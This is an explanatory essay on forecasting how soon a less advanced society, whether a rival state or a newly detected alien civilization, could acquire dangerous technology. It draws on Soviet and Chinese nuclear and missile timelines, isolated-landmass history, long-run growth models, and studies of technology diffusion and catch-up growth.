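# How quickly a less advanced society can reach dangerous technology, and how to forecast it

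## What exactly is being forecast?

A society with better technology than its neighbours has practical reasons to ask how long its advantage will last and, above all, how soon one of them could seriously harm it. Governments have asked these questions about rival states since the start of the nuclear age. The same questions come up, more speculatively, in discussions of life on other planets.

In August 1945, the United States had just dropped two atomic bombs on Japan and was the only country with atomic weapons. Its choices about diplomacy, demobilization and the stationing of troops depended on how long that would last. In *How Long Until Armageddon?*, the historian Gordin writes that American planners and pundits asked, "How much time do we have?" The only rival with both the motive and the resources to build a bomb was the Soviet Union. The American monopoly lasted four years, less than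 almost anyone had forecast.

Now suppose that a civilization with very good telescopes picks up the first signs of industry on a planet around another star. It has no spies there and no shared history to go on, and what it sees is old, because the light took time to arrive. It may still want to know whether the inhabitants could become a danger, and when. (The dark forest argument, on which civilizations have reason to fear one another because none can be sure of the others' intentions, leans heavily on the possibility that the answer is "soon".)

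### The basic terms

The *leader* is the society with the most advanced technology in a given field, and a *follower* is one that is behind it. A society can lead in one field and follow in another. In 1949 the United States led in atomic bombs, but in May 1957 the Soviet Union made the world's first test flight of an intercontinental ballistic missile (ICBM), according to Air Power Australia's *RVSN Analysis*, a study of the Soviet and Russian missile forces.

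The *lag* is the time since the leader reached the follower's current level. The first American nuclear test was on 16 July 1945 and the first Soviet one was on 29 August 1949, so on the day of the Soviet test the lag was four years and about six weeks. The *capability gap* is the difference in performance at one moment, measured in whatever units suit the technology. If the leader's best missile flies 12,000 km and the follower's flies 3,000 km, the gap is 9,000 km. *Catch-up* means that the follower is getting closer to the leader. A follower that was 30 years behind in 1950 and 10 years behind in 1980 was catching up, whether or not it ever drew level.

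Followers differ in how much help they get. *Unaided development* is progress by a society that has no more advanced society to learn from, as when the peoples of the Americas took up farming without any contact with Eurasian farmers. *Diffusion* is the spread of knowledge, people or equipment from a leader to a follower, by trade, teaching, publication or theft. The Soviet bomb project drew on several of these channels. *How the CIA Missed Stalin's Bomb* (Steury, 2005) lists information that became public after the war, espionage, German scientists, and the certainty that such a bomb could work. A leader reveals that a technology works by using it where others can see.

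*Tacit knowledge* is skill that people pass on through practice and that documents do not convey. It is one reason to exchange people as well as documents. The Nuclear Threat Initiative's *China Nuclear Overview* reports that about 260 Chinese nuclear scientists and engineers went to the Soviet Union between 1955 and 1959, and roughly as many Soviet experts went to China. *Absorptive capacity* is a society's ability to use foreign technology, which depends on education, institutions, industry and organisation. The Soviet Union also sent China missiles and blueprints, according to Wisconsin Project's *Chinese Missiles Threat and Capability*. These would have been of little use to a country without engineers, but China's Ministry of Defense had set up an academy to develop missiles in 1956.

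A *reference class* is the set of past cases that a forecaster treats as comparable, and a *base rate* is how often the outcome occurred in that set. In *Achieving Nuclear Ambitions*, the political scientist Hymans counts 17 states that launched a dedicated effort to build a nuclear explosive. Ten had succeeded when he wrote, a base rate of 59%. Among projects that began in 1970 or later, the rate drops to three in ten, with Iran's outcome then still open. So the choice of reference class can change the forecast more than anything the forecaster knows about the particular state.

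A *hazard rate* is the chance that an event happens in the next period, given that it has not happened yet. If a state without a weapons project has a 5% chance each year of starting one, the chance that it starts one within ten years is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%. *Regression to the mean* is the tendency of unusually fast or slow growth to be followed by growth nearer the average. If economies typically grow by 2% a year, one that has just grown by 9% a year for a decade will probably grow more slowly in the next, because some of that growth came from luck or one-time gains.

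### What makes a technology dangerous

*Dangerous technology* here means technology that lets its owner do grave harm to the more advanced society, such as nuclear weapons with a means of delivery. Bostrom's *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* offers one yardstick for grave harm. It counts a civilization as devastated by anything at least as bad as the death of 15% of the world's population, or a fall in world output of more than half for over a decade. Applied to the more advanced society alone, the first threshold would be the death of 15% of its own people. This is a high bar, and most governments would worry about losing a single city.

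Bostrom considers both how destructive a technology is and how easily someone could use it to cause harm, and greater destructiveness can make up for greater difficulty. If five semi-skilled people needed a year to make one bulky, low-yield nuclear device, he thinks the technology might not meet his threshold. If the same team could spend that year making a biological agent that kills billions from a single release, it would meet it. Ease also affects timing, because an easier weapon comes within reach at a lower level of development and fewer people need to want it. Incentives matter too, since a weapon that gives an advantage to whoever strikes first is dangerous even if only large states can build it.

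Bostrom's main concern is what a civilization might do to itself. When he cites societies destroyed by inventions made elsewhere, the more advanced society harms the less advanced one, as with European seafaring and the indigenous peoples of the Americas and Australia. A less advanced society can endanger a more advanced one only if its technology remains dangerous despite the other's advantage in everything else. Muskets don't meet this condition against a modern army, but a nuclear weapon of a forty-year-old design does, because it can still destroy a city.

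### Overtaking, crossing a threshold, and delivery

"They will catch up in twenty years" could refer to three different events. The follower might overtake the leader. It might reach a fixed dangerous threshold, such as a working bomb, while still far behind. Or it might become able to deliver such a weapon to the leader's territory.

A follower can reach a dangerous level of technology without ever overtaking the leader. Suppose the leader's technology scores 1 in year 0 and its score doubles every ten years, the follower always stays exactly 20 years behind, and the dangerous threshold is a score of 16. The follower then crosses the threshold in year 60, 20 years after the leader.

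| Year | Leader | Follower | Capability gap | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 4 | 1 | 3 | 20 years |
| 40 | 16 | 4 | 12 | 20 years |
| 60 | 64 | 16 | 48 | 20 years |
| 80 | 256 | 64 | 192 | 20 years |

The follower crosses the threshold in year 60. It is still as many years behind the leader as it was in year 20, and the gap in capability is sixteen times as wide. In general, if the leader reached the threshold in year *T* and the lag is a constant *k* years, the follower reaches it in year *T* + *k*. Catching up would bring that date forward, but the follower will reach the threshold without catching up unless its progress stalls first.

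The weak point in this reasoning is its assumption that the score a follower needs in order to do harm is fixed. If the leader's defences improve, that score rises, and then the size of the gap matters. Similarly, Bostrom says that a vulnerability closes once people can affordably stop the damage, though he adds that there may be no such protection against nuclear weapons. Whether a lead gives lasting safety therefore depends a good deal on whether defence against the particular weapon is possible.

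A state's ability to deliver a weapon develops on a different schedule from its ability to build one. In March 1956, more than six years after the first Soviet test, American intelligence agencies were still separately estimating the Soviet ability to attack the United States. The CIA's *Soviet Gross Capabilities for Attack on the US and Key Overseas Installations* (1956) put the Soviet heavy bomber force at about 75 aircraft and listed other limits: few high-yield weapons, cramped forward bases, and probably no refuelling in flight. It nevertheless estimated that as many as 500 bombers could reach their target areas, while warning that the evidence was incomplete and sometimes fragmentary. On that estimate, delivery was already possible in 1956 and still getting easier, so delivery, unlike a first test, is a matter of degree.

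The launch of the satellite Sputnik in October 1957 raised the prospect of a weapon that would be harder to stop. Kristensen and Norris (2009), in *Nuclear U.S. and Soviet/Russian Intercontinental Ballistic Missiles, 1959-2008*, describe the fear that if Moscow could put a satellite into space, it could eventually send a warhead anywhere on Earth. The Soviet military approved its first ICBM for service in January 1960, a little over ten years after the first Soviet bomb test. China took about 17 years. It tested a bomb in October 1964, and its first missile able to reach targets throughout the United States entered service in 1981, according to *DF-5*, a profile of the missile by the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington research institute. The gap is shorter if a threat to the leader's forces abroad counts as a threat to the leader, because China had already aimed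 a shorter-range missile at American bases in Japan.

The order of these events can also vary. The Soviet Union acquired nuclear weapons while behind the United States, then took the lead in testing long-range missiles before it had one in service. China acquired nuclear weapons and intercontinental missiles without overtaking the United States in either.

American forecasters of the 1940s often left open which event they meant, which Gordin calls the problem of specification. "Having the bomb" could mean knowing the basic principles, running a reactor, producing the fuel, testing a device, holding a stockpile or being able to strike the American heartland. Two people who both said "five years" could therefore be predicting different events. The CIA's analysts were clearer in October 1946, when they gave one range for a first bomb (1950 to 1953) and a separate date for a stockpile (1956).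 Those dates were too late, but they were specific enough to check.

### Two starting points for the clock

A duration also needs a starting point. The two natural choices are the society's present level of technology and the day it decides to build the dangerous technology.

The physicist Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction on 12 September 1933, almost twelve years before the first American test of an atomic bomb. The wartime project took about three and a half years. Both figures are fair answers to "how long did it take?", but a forecaster who applies the shorter one to a country that has only just had the idea will expect a bomb far too soon.

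Even the decision can be hard to date. Time's *Science Striking Twelve* recalls that two physicists from the American project, Frederick Seitz and Hans Bethe, estimated in 1946 that a determined nation could copy the work in about five years. The Soviet Union did it in a little over four, counting from Hiroshima, but the magazine adds that the Soviets may have started sooner. Gordin confirms that they began to work out the physics in the middle of the war, which would add two or three years to the total. Hymans counts from 1945 for the Soviet Union and from 1955 for China, whereas the Wisconsin Project says Mao Zedong called for atomic bombs in 1956. A forecast can also lose its starting point. According to Gordin, people who said "five years" in 1945 were saying the same in 1947 and 1949, by which time they meant five years from the date they were speaking.

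The choice of starting point matters much more for the newly detected civilization. Its time to danger is the wait for the necessary science, plus the wait for someone to decide to start a project, plus the length of the project. The first two were close to zero for the Soviet Union in 1945. On a planet that has just acquired steam engines, the wait for the science may be most of the total. We can't estimate that wait from weapons projects on Earth, because they all began after the necessary physics was known.

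### Whether a society will decide, and how long it then needs

Hymans notes that policymakers typically ask analysts what might cause a possible nuclear state to seek the bomb, and how quickly it could succeed if it did. The evidence for one question is of little use for the other. A forecaster can estimate how long projects take by studying past projects, from the decision to start until the first successful test (or, in the rare cases without a test, the first usable weapon). Estimating how likely a state is to start a project also requires data on states that could have started one but never did. Hymans's 17 cases exclude those states by design, so a forecaster can't use them alone to estimate the chance that another state will start.

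The same knowledge about how long projects take can lead to very different forecasts, depending on whether a project has started. Suppose that a project takes seven years and always succeeds, and that we want to know whether a follower will have the weapon within ten. A follower that starts work today will have it. If the follower has not started, and has a 5% chance of doing so each year, it must start within the first three years to finish in time, and the chance of that is 1 − 0.95³, or about 14%.

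Politics affects how long a project takes as well as whether it starts. Hymans argues that leaders who undermine their scientists' professional standards slow down their own bomb projects. The decision to start and the project's duration can also be linked. Stalin wanted the bomb badly enough to start a project and to sacrifice civilian needs to it. States that expect quick success may be more likely to start, in which case the record of those that did will make the prospects of the rest look better than they are.

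### How short is "a short time"?

Whether a follower is quick or slow depends on the leader's response time, which is how long the leader needs to notice the threat and then act on it. If the leader takes two years to detect a weapons project and ten to build a defence, a follower that needs eight years from deciding to build the weapon is quick, and one that needs thirty is slow. A leader that could detect the project and build a defence within a year would have plenty of time in either case.

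The leader has to notice the project, which is much harder than noticing the result. The Americans detected the first Soviet nuclear test quickly. Burr's *Intelligence and the Detection of the First Soviet Nuclear Test, September 1949* relates that an American weather aircraft set out on a routine flight from Japan to Alaska on 1 September 1949, three days after the test. According to History News Network, President Truman had a report of abnormal radioactivity over the northern Pacific by 9 September, eleven days after the test, and the White House announced the explosion on 23 September. But Stalin had ordered the push for a bomb in 1945, and Steury reports that by March 1948 the CIA's field officers were saying that no useful scientific information of any kind was coming out of the country. By the time the Americans had proof, it was too late to prepare for a first Soviet bomb.

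Distance greatly lengthens the response time. A leader 1,000 light-years away sees the follower as it was 1,000 years ago, and any message or ship it sends will take at least another 1,000 years to arrive. Even an immediate response will reach a society at least 2,000 years older than the one the leader saw. Distance doesn't reduce the time the leader has to prepare defences at home, because the follower's weapons have to cross the same distance. If the follower becomes able to attack 300 years after the light left it, its first attack can arrive no sooner than 300 years after the leader saw that light.

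## How long does a society need when it has no one to learn from?

We know of only one society that has gone from farming to nuclear weapons without a more advanced one to learn from, and it took about 11,400 years. "Society" here has to mean the whole connected population of Europe, Asia and Africa, which later grew to include the rest of the world, because no single people got from farming to nuclear weapons on its own. Farmers in the Near East, printers in China and engineers in England all contributed, and peoples constantly copied one another, but there was no more advanced society outside the group to copy.

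The dates before 1500 are approximate.

| Step | Date | Years to next step | Years to the bomb |
|---|---|---|---|
| Farming in the Near East | 9500 BC | 6,300 | 11,400 |
| Writing in Mesopotamia | 3200 BC | 2,000 | 5,100 |
| Widespread ironworking | 1200 BC | 2,650 | 3,100 |
| Movable-type printing in Europe | 1450 | 260 | 495 |
| Newcomen's steam engine | 1712 | 119 | 233 |
| Faraday's electric generator | 1831 | 107 | 114 |
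| Nuclear fission | December 1938 | under 7 | under 7 |
| First atomic bomb | July 1945 | – | – |

The intervals depend on which milestones one picks. Chinese printers had movable type by the 1040s, and using that date would make the interval before printing four centuries shorter and the one after it four centuries longer. The intervals also don't shrink steadily, since iron to printing took longer than writing to iron. But with any reasonable choice of milestones, the early steps take thousands of years each and those near the end take about a century.

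The first atomic bomb was built in 1945, about 11,200 years after farming began, so farming societies were less than 200 years from the bomb for under 2% of that time. In 1745 the best engines in the world were pumping water out of mines. An estimate based only on the period since then would put a pre-industrial society about two centuries from nuclear weapons, which is too short for every farming society in the 11,000 years before 1745.

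Quoting the whole record has the opposite effect and makes progress look negligible. *Stagnation and Innovation Before Agriculture*, an economics paper on the period before farming, describes technological progress as extremely slow for almost all of the 200,000 years that anatomically modern humans have existed. An average over that span gives no reassurance about a society that already has steam engines. The last column of the table is more useful than either summary because it starts from the level a society has reached.

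### Separate landmasses as trials

The closest thing to a repeat of the experiment began around 10,000 BC, when melting ice raised the seas and flooded the land bridges to the Americas, Australia and Tasmania. *Population Growth and Technological Change* (Kremer 1993) compares how advanced each region's technology was by about 1500, just after Columbus restored contact.

| Region | Land (million km²) | Population (millions) | People per km² |
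|---|---|---|---|
| Old World | 84 | 407 | 4.85 |
| Americas | 38 | 14 | 0.36 |
| Australia | 7.7 | 0.2 | 0.026 |
| Tasmania | 0.068 | 0.001–0.005 | 0.018–0.074 |

Technology followed the same order as land area. The Old World was the most advanced. The Americas came next, with farming, cities and elaborate calendars, followed by mainland Australia, where people lived by hunting and gathering. The Tasmanians lacked even mainland tools such as the boomerang and the spear-thrower. On Flinders Island, which is smaller still, the last inhabitants died out about 4,000 years after the sea cut them off. Kremer argues that more land supports more people, who together have more ideas.

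If every ranking of the four inhabited regions had been equally likely, this one would have come up one time in 24. That is suggestive, but four cases are too few to separate the effect of population from the effects of other things that come with more land, such as more plants and animals to domesticate.

The gaps between the regions matter more here than their ranking. Writing appeared in Mesoamerica in the first millennium BC, more than 2,000 years after Mesopotamia. In 1500 nobody in the Americas smelted iron, which the Old World had been using widely for about 2,700 years, and Australians had not taken up farming. European contact then ended these regions' independent development, so we know only that each would have needed longer than the Old World did, not how much longer. The 11,400 years is therefore the fastest time among the four regions, not the average.

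Partial isolation had milder effects. Kremer notes that Britain fell behind after the sea separated it from the continent around 5500 BC, and that it got farming around 4000 BC and metalworking around 2300 BC, both from immigrants. (How often outside help lets a society catch up quickly is a separate question, with much better data.)

### Does an early lead last?

Comin, Easterly and Gong (2010) scored the territories of more than 100 present-day countries on the technologies in use there in 1000 BC, AD 0 and AD 1500. Each territory's score for a given date is the average of its scores in five sectors, which range from 0 to 1. Korea in 1000 BC, for example, scores 1 in both agriculture and industry, 0.5 in both transport and weapons, and 0 in communications, for an average of 0.6.

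Places that were far behind in 1000 BC were usually still behind in AD 1500. The correlation between the scores for those two dates is 0.69, so the earlier score accounts for a little under half of the variation in the later one. Much of that is the difference between continents. With continents held constant, the estimated effect of the earlier score falls by about two-thirds.

The order among the leaders was much less stable. Western Europe scored 0.65 in 1000 BC, well below China at 0.90 and the Middle East at 0.95. By 1500 it was first, at 0.94, with China at 0.88 and the Middle East at 0.70. A forecaster in 1000 BC who expected the most advanced region to industrialise first would have been wrong.

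Technology in 1500 also predicts income in 2002. It explains 18% of the variation in income between countries, or 50% if each country gets the technology score of the places its present population came from. Technology scores from 1000 BC and AD 0 have no robust link to present income.

The older data are crude, as Comin and colleagues acknowledge. For the first two dates, they count any area with written history as having every technology on the list, which hides differences among the most advanced societies. *Another, Simpler Look*, a reply that follows eight to eleven regions over as much as ten millennia, finds that their ranking holds only for limited periods. The two results are compatible, because societies that are far behind tend to stay behind for a very long time, even though slight leads tend not to last that long.

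### Technology can be lost

An isolated society may also lose technology it already has. Henrich (2004) argues in *Demography and Cultural Evolution* that the Tasmanians lost valuable skills over some 8,000 years, probably including how to make bone tools, cold-weather clothing, nets and fishing spears. At European contact their toolkit had only about 24 items, while Australians 200 km away had nearly all of these and hundreds more. The clearest evidence of loss is the bone tools found at Rocky Cape. There was one for every three stone tools 7,000 years ago. By 4,000 years ago there was one for every fifteen, and by about 3,500 years ago there were none.

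Henrich's explanation is a model of imperfect copying. Suppose that *N* people learn to make nets, and that each tries to copy the best net-maker. A typical copy falls short of the original by an amount α. The results also scatter, by an amount β, so a few learners do better than the person they copied. In a larger group the best person stands further above the average, by about β ln *N*. The change in average skill per generation is then

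Δz = −α + β(0.577 + ln *N*),

where 0.577 is a constant that comes from the assumed shape of the scatter. Skill improves only if *N* is greater than e^(α/β − 0.577). If a skill is fairly hard to copy, with α/β = 7, a group needs about 620 learners to keep it. At α/β = 8 it needs about 1,670. Henrich puts the Tasmanian pool at roughly 800 learners, so on these numbers they would keep the first skill and gradually lose the second. That would also explain why their simple stone tools improved while more complicated equipment disappeared.

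Other archaeologists have suggested that the Tasmanians gave up technologies that weren't worth the trouble in a harsh maritime climate. Henrich replies that the people of Tierra del Fuego, which is further south and colder, had bows, barbed spears, seal nets and sewn clothing. They were also at least twice as numerous as the Tasmanians and stayed in contact with groups to the north. The comparison seems a good reply to the climate explanation, but it doesn't show that population was the cause.

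*Population size does not explain past changes in cultural complexity* (Vaesen, Collard and colleagues, 2016) is the most thorough attack on the model. It objects that people in small societies mostly learn from their parents rather than from the best practitioner. Henrich had already shown that learning partly from parents slows the process without moving the threshold. But if people learn *only* from their parents, or copy whatever is most common, the population effect disappears. Vaesen and colleagues think the ethnographic record favours learning from parents alone, or from parents first and then from others at random. They add that a shrinking group could make up for lost talent by practising more.

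Tests of the population hypothesis on real societies have had mixed results. *Expanding the causal menu*, a 2024 review, cites a count in which more than two-thirds of tests failed to support it, and reports that among hunter-gatherers the risk of running out of food predicts toolkits better than population size does. But *Population Size and Cultural Evolution in Nonindustrial Food-Producing Societies* (Collard, Ruttle and colleagues, 2013) found that the larger of 40 farming and herding groups had richer and more complex toolkits. That result is probably more relevant here, because every known route to advanced weapons includes farming.

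Whether Tasmanian culture became simpler overall is also disputed. According to one review, Tasmanians lost simple bone tools but went on to make more complex things, such as canoes, so their culture as a whole did not become simpler. The review is cited in a report of an experiment with paper planes, in which people who saw more examples did not improve more. It seems fairly certain that the bone tools disappeared, but less clear why. Even without an explanation, the disappearance matters for a forecast of unaided development, because it means that a small isolated society might move away from a dangerous threshold for thousands of years.

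### Models of accelerating growth

Kremer also tried to explain why the steps came faster and faster. In his model, output is

Y = A·p^a,

where A is the level of technology, p is population, and a is less than 1 because extra workers on the same land add less and less. When people have more than they need to subsist, their numbers grow until the surplus is gone. The level of technology therefore determines how many people there are. Each person also has the same small chance g of inventing something, and an invention costs no more if a million people use it than if ten do. Technology therefore grows at the rate g·p. Putting the two halves together gives

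growth rate of population = k·p, where k = g/(1 − a).

Doubling the population doubles its growth rate, so each doubling takes half as long as the one before, whereas in ordinary exponential growth every doubling takes equally long. Starting from a population p₀, the formula reaches infinity after 1/(k·p₀) years. No real population can do that, so the date is best read as the point by which growth has become explosive and the model must fail. In our own history, that point falls in the industrial era.

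The model fits the broad pattern of long-run population growth surprisingly well. In Kremer's data, world population grew by less than 0.00073% a year from 200,000 to 10,000 BC, by 0.037% a year from 10,000 BC to AD 1, and by 0.073% a year from AD 1 to 1600. Over the whole period the data cover, each additional billion people is associated with an annual growth rate about 0.52 percentage points higher.

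The formula is much worse at predicting dates. With that coefficient and Kremer's figure of 4 million people in 10,000 BC, it puts the explosion around AD 37,700. Starting from the 170 million people of AD 1, it gives about 1120, and starting from 1950, it gives 2026. In 1960 three electrical engineers used a similar equation to predict that population would become infinite on Friday, 13 November 2026, though Kremer presumes they were joking. Population growth peaked at about 2% a year in the 1960s. Kremer's explanation is that people have fewer children once they are rich enough, and he builds this into a fuller version of the model.

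The same formula can estimate how long each isolated landmass would have needed. Kremer sets k so that the Old World reaches its actual population density in 1500, and assumes that all four regions started with equal density in 10,000 BC. On those assumptions, the explosion comes after about 11,600 years in the Old World, 25,000 in the Americas, 126,000 in Australia and 14 million in Tasmania. These are not serious forecasts, since the Americas had over six times the density in 1500 that the model predicts. If we fit k to the Americas' own figures instead, their wait drops to about 12,600 years, which moves the date from around AD 15,300 to around AD 2570. Kremer suggests that errors in the starting population, differences in land quality and the treatment of sub-Saharan Africa may account for part of the mismatch.

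Hanson (2000) takes a different view of the same history. Instead of one continuous acceleration, there is a sequence of growth modes, such as hunting, farming and industry, and each grows exponentially at its own steady rate. In the simplest version, world output is a sum:

W(t) = c₁·2^(t/τ₁) + c₂·2^(t/τ₂) + c₃·2^(t/τ₃),

where each τ is a doubling time and each c is the size of that mode at the start. A fast mode can be present for a long time without anyone noticing and then take over abruptly. To use round numbers for illustration, suppose that farming output doubles every 1,000 years and industrial output every 15. If industry is 1% the size of farming, it will draw level in about a century.

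The two views disagree about whether a farming society's growth shows how far off industry is. If Kremer is right, population and growth rate give some indication. If growth comes in modes, a farming society could grow at the same rate for 2,000 years or 20,000 before the next mode starts, and its growth beforehand would not show which. The equation for modes describes past transitions and has no term for when a new one will begin. Kremer's data don't settle which view is right. His test finds no significant break at 1800 when he uses the full series, but it can find one when he ends the series in 1960.

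Roodman (2020), in *Modeling the Human Trajectory*, adds chance. A growth equation of this kind, for output Y alone, is

dY = (s·Y^(1+B) + δ·Y) dt + σ·Y^(1+B/2) dW.

The part before dt is the predictable change over a short time. Growth is exponential if B is zero and accelerates if B is above zero. With B = 1 and δ = 0, the predictable part has the same form as Kremer's equation. The last term adds random shocks, with σ setting their size. Each shock changes the level from which later growth starts, so an early one can shift the eventual explosion by a very long time. In Kremer's formula, if a society loses so much technology that it can support only two-thirds as many people, its remaining wait grows by half, for example from 1,000 years to 1,500.

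The model therefore gives a distribution of outcomes instead of one path. Roodman reports that when it is fitted to world output since 10,000 BC, most observations fall between the 40th and 60th percentiles of its predictions. A perfectly calibrated model would put only a fifth of them there, so the predicted ranges are mostly too wide, perhaps because the shocks have to be large enough to allow for the nineteenth century. Even so, the model gives that century's growth surge only about a one-in-ten chance, and it also fits the steady growth of recent decades badly. One reader, commenting on *Modeling the Human Trajectory*, took its result to be a 50% chance of infinite output before 2047. Roodman takes the fit as a sign that the human system is unstable, not that growth is destined to keep rising.

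All these models also rely on largely the same data. DeLong (1998) starts from population figures that Kremer used. It had income estimates only from 1820 onward, and inferred earlier incomes from a relation between population growth and income that Hanson says seems valid for roughly 1850 to 1950. Hanson then used DeLong's series. What We Owe the Future's *How have global population and GDP per capita changed over human history* (2023) adds that Maddison, the other main source, drew heavily on the same population atlas for everything before 1500. Estimates of world output in the distant past are therefore largely derived from population estimates, so agreement between population models and output models is weaker confirmation than it looks.

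### One completed case

The landmasses were not fully independent trials. All their inhabitants descended from people who already had language, fire and stone tools, so the comparison covers only the last 12,000 years or so. They also shared a climate, and farming began separately in several parts of the world within a few thousand years of the end of the ice age, which suggests a common cause. If so, these cases are not independent measurements of how long people take to invent farming, and we have little idea how long it would have taken if the climate had never improved.

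We also can't infer from our own success how likely a society is to reach nuclear physics in a given time, at least on the simplest view. Suppose that half of all farming societies get there within 12,000 years, or that only one in a million does. In both cases, anyone who knows enough physics to ask the question will find that their own society made it. (Some philosophers would favour the first possibility because more people would exist to ask.) We should also expect to find every other landmass behind us, because the first society to get there will always find the others behind. But we could not have known in advance how far behind they would be, and gaps of thousands of years suggest that the time needed varies a great deal.

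The same selection may affect the 11,400-year figure. If farming societies tend to collapse or stagnate permanently after, say, 15,000 years, then only the faster ones ever produce anyone to measure the time, so every measured time will be short.

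## How often do lagging societies close the gap quickly?

A less advanced society can save thousands of years by learning from a more advanced one. In 1868 Japan exported mainly silk and tea, and by 1906 one of its own dockyards had launched a battleship. Few lagging societies have done as well. *China 2030* (2013), a study by the World Bank and a Chinese government research centre, found that only 13 of the 101 economies with middle incomes in 1960 had reached high incomes by 2008.

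A society's income is an imperfect guide to whether it can build dangerous technology. China tested its first atomic bomb in 1964, when its income per head was well under a tenth of America's. But a society that grows richer can usually afford more engineers and weapons, and economists have measured income for more countries, and over longer periods, than almost anything else.

### Does it help to be behind?

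In *Economic Backwardness in Historical Perspective* (1962), the economic historian Alexander Gerschenkron expected late industrialisation to begin with a sudden spurt, and the spurt to be faster in more backward countries. He argued that a late starter can borrow machines and methods that the leader spent decades working out, and can go straight to the newest version. The further behind a country is, the more it can borrow and the more it gains from starting. Such countries also lack private capital and experienced businessmen, so they need a substitute. Big investment banks filled this role in Germany, and the state filled it in Russia, which was further behind.

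Poorer countries do not always grow faster than richer ones. *Converging to Convergence* (Kremer, Willis and You, 2021) cites an estimate that the ratio between the incomes of the richest and poorest countries rose about fivefold from 1870 to 1990.

The economist Moses Abramovitz explained the discrepancy in *Catching Up, Forging Ahead, and Falling Behind* (1986). In his view, a technological gap gives a country only the potential to grow quickly, and whether it does depends on its "social capability". This concept is close to absorptive capacity and includes education, experience of running large enterprises, and financial and political institutions. The countries with the best prospects are technologically backward but socially advanced. The leader's technology also has to suit the follower. American mass production relied on cheap raw materials and a huge home market, which most of Europe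 didn't have in 1900.

Abramovitz compared the United States with 15 other countries that are now industrialised. Their average output per hour of work fell from 77% of the American level in 1870 to 46% in 1950, then rose to 75% by 1979. The rapid recovery fits his account, since by 1950 these countries had many American methods to copy and the trained people to copy them.

Abramovitz admitted that nobody knew how to measure social capability. If forecasters can recognise it only after the growth has happened, they can't use it to predict which countries will grow quickly.

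### How long technologies take to arrive

Comin and Hobijn (2010), in *An Exploration of Technology Diffusion*, estimated how long 15 technologies took to reach 166 countries, using data from 1820 to 2003. The technologies include steamships, railways, telephones, electricity and personal computers. On average, countries adopted them 45 years after their invention. An earlier version of the paper, Comin and Hobijn (2008), reports an average lag of 47 years, a median of 35 and a standard deviation of 39, so the typical lag is shorter than the average, and lags vary widely.

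Comin and Hobijn inferred these adoption dates from the shape of each country's usage curve, not from when the first railway or telephone appeared there. The curve climbs steeply soon after a technology arrives and then flattens, so if Argentina's curve is steeper than America's in the same year, Argentina probably started later. They date the invention of steam and motor ships to a 1788 patent, and estimate that the ships were adopted in 1813 in the United States, 1868 in Argentina, 1901 in Japan and 1959 in Nigeria.

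The estimate of 1901 for Japanese steamships describes the growth of a whole merchant fleet. Japan already had steamships in the 1850s, and the model fits its fleet badly, partly because the Second World War destroyed most of it. A few units of a weapon may be enough to make a follower dangerous, so the average lag probably overstates how long that takes. But it may understate the time needed to get nuclear weapons, which nobody sells, because a country that buys ten airliners counts as having adopted aviation even if it couldn't build one.

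Newer technologies have spread faster. On average, the lag between a technology's invention and its arrival in a country fell by 4.3 years for each decade later it was invented. Steamships and railways took about a century to reach half the countries in the sample, while personal computers and the internet took less than 15 years. Part of this trend may arise because the data end in 2003. A technology invented in 1983 can't show a lag of more than 20 years, however long the last countries eventually take. But the trend is almost as steep among technologies invented before 1950, where the cut-off matters much less, so it is probably real.

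Differences between technologies account for 54% of the variation in lags and differences between countries for 18%, with another 11% that the method can't assign to either alone. This suggests that knowing the technology helps a forecaster more than knowing the country.

A country can get a technology early without using it widely. *If Technology Has Arrived Everywhere, Why has Income Diverged?* (Comin and Mestieri, 2013) models arrival and use separately: a late start shifts a country's usage curve to the right, and light use shifts it down. A later version, *If Technology Has Arrived Everywhere* (2022), applies this approach to 25 technologies in 139 countries. Over two centuries, poor countries' delays in adopting new technologies moved closer to those of rich countries, but the gap in how intensively they used them grew. The abstract of the 2018 version, reproduced in Marginal Revolution's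 *If technology has arrived everywhere, why has income diverged?* (2018), attributes much of the nineteenth century's divergence in income to adoption delays.

Comin, Hobijn and Rovito's *Five Facts You Need to Know About Technology Diffusion* finds that the gap between countries' levels of use of a typical technology shrinks by 4% a year, so half of it would close in about 17 years. This can be consistent with the earlier finding if followers gain ground within each technology while each new technology starts with a wider gap in use. A gap in use matters more for some dangerous technologies than for others. A follower that uses little electricity may still have enough for one weapons project, whereas a large missile force needs a broad industrial base.

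### How long would it take to draw level?

Suppose the leader's income per head is *R* times the follower's, and that incomes grow at steady rates *g* for the leader and *f* for the follower. After *t* years the ratio is *R*·e^((g − f)t). It reaches 1 when

t = ln *R* / (*f* − *g*).

A ratio of 8 is realistic. According to News Ghana's *World Bank Projects Weakest Decade for Global Growth Since 1960s*, the World Bank expects income per head in developing economies to be 12% of the level in advanced ones, a ratio of a little over 8. The natural logarithm of 8 is 2.08.

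| Follower's growth advantage | Years to half the leader's income | Years to parity |
|---|---|---|
| 1 point a year | 139 | 208 |
| 3 points a year | 46 | 69 |
| 6 points a year | 23 | 35 |

The time a follower takes to catch up depends much more on its growth advantage than on the starting gap. If followers grow 3 percentage points a year faster than the leader, one that starts 16 times poorer than the leader needs only 23 years more than one that starts 8 times poorer. With an advantage of 1 point instead of 3, either follower would need three times as long. A forecaster therefore needs to know how often followers grow that much faster than the leader, and for how long.

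### Bursts of growth are common, but they rarely last

*Growth Accelerations* (Ricardo Hausmann, Lant Pritchett and Dani Rodrik, 2005) looks for turning points in growth. It counts an acceleration when income per head grew by at least 3.5% a year for eight years, and at least 2 percentage points a year faster than in the previous eight. To exclude mere recoveries from a slump, it also requires output to end above its previous peak.

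One study of 110 countries between 1957 and 1992 found more than 80 growth accelerations, and 60 of the countries had at least one. A country had about a 2.8% chance of starting one in any year, or about 25% over a decade. Roughly half of the countries that accelerated kept growing by more than 2% a year in the following decade. Economic reform raised the chance of a lasting acceleration, but most reforms didn't produce one, and most accelerations had no obvious cause in the usual economic variables.

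A burst of this size does little to close a large gap. If the leader grows by 2% a year and the follower by 3.5%, a ratio of 8 between them falls only to 7.1 after eight years. The 25% is a base rate for starting to grow quickly, so using it as the chance of catching up would seriously overstate that chance.

In *Asiaphoria Meets Regression to the Mean* (2014), Pritchett and Lawrence Summers found that the correlation across countries between growth in one decade and growth in the next is only about 0.2 to 0.3. If average growth is 2%, the spread of growth rates stays the same, and the correlation is 0.3, then the best forecast for a country that has just grown by 8% a year is 2 + 0.3 × 6, or 3.8%. Growth above 6% a year typically lasted about nine years, then tended to fall to about 2%, close to the world average.

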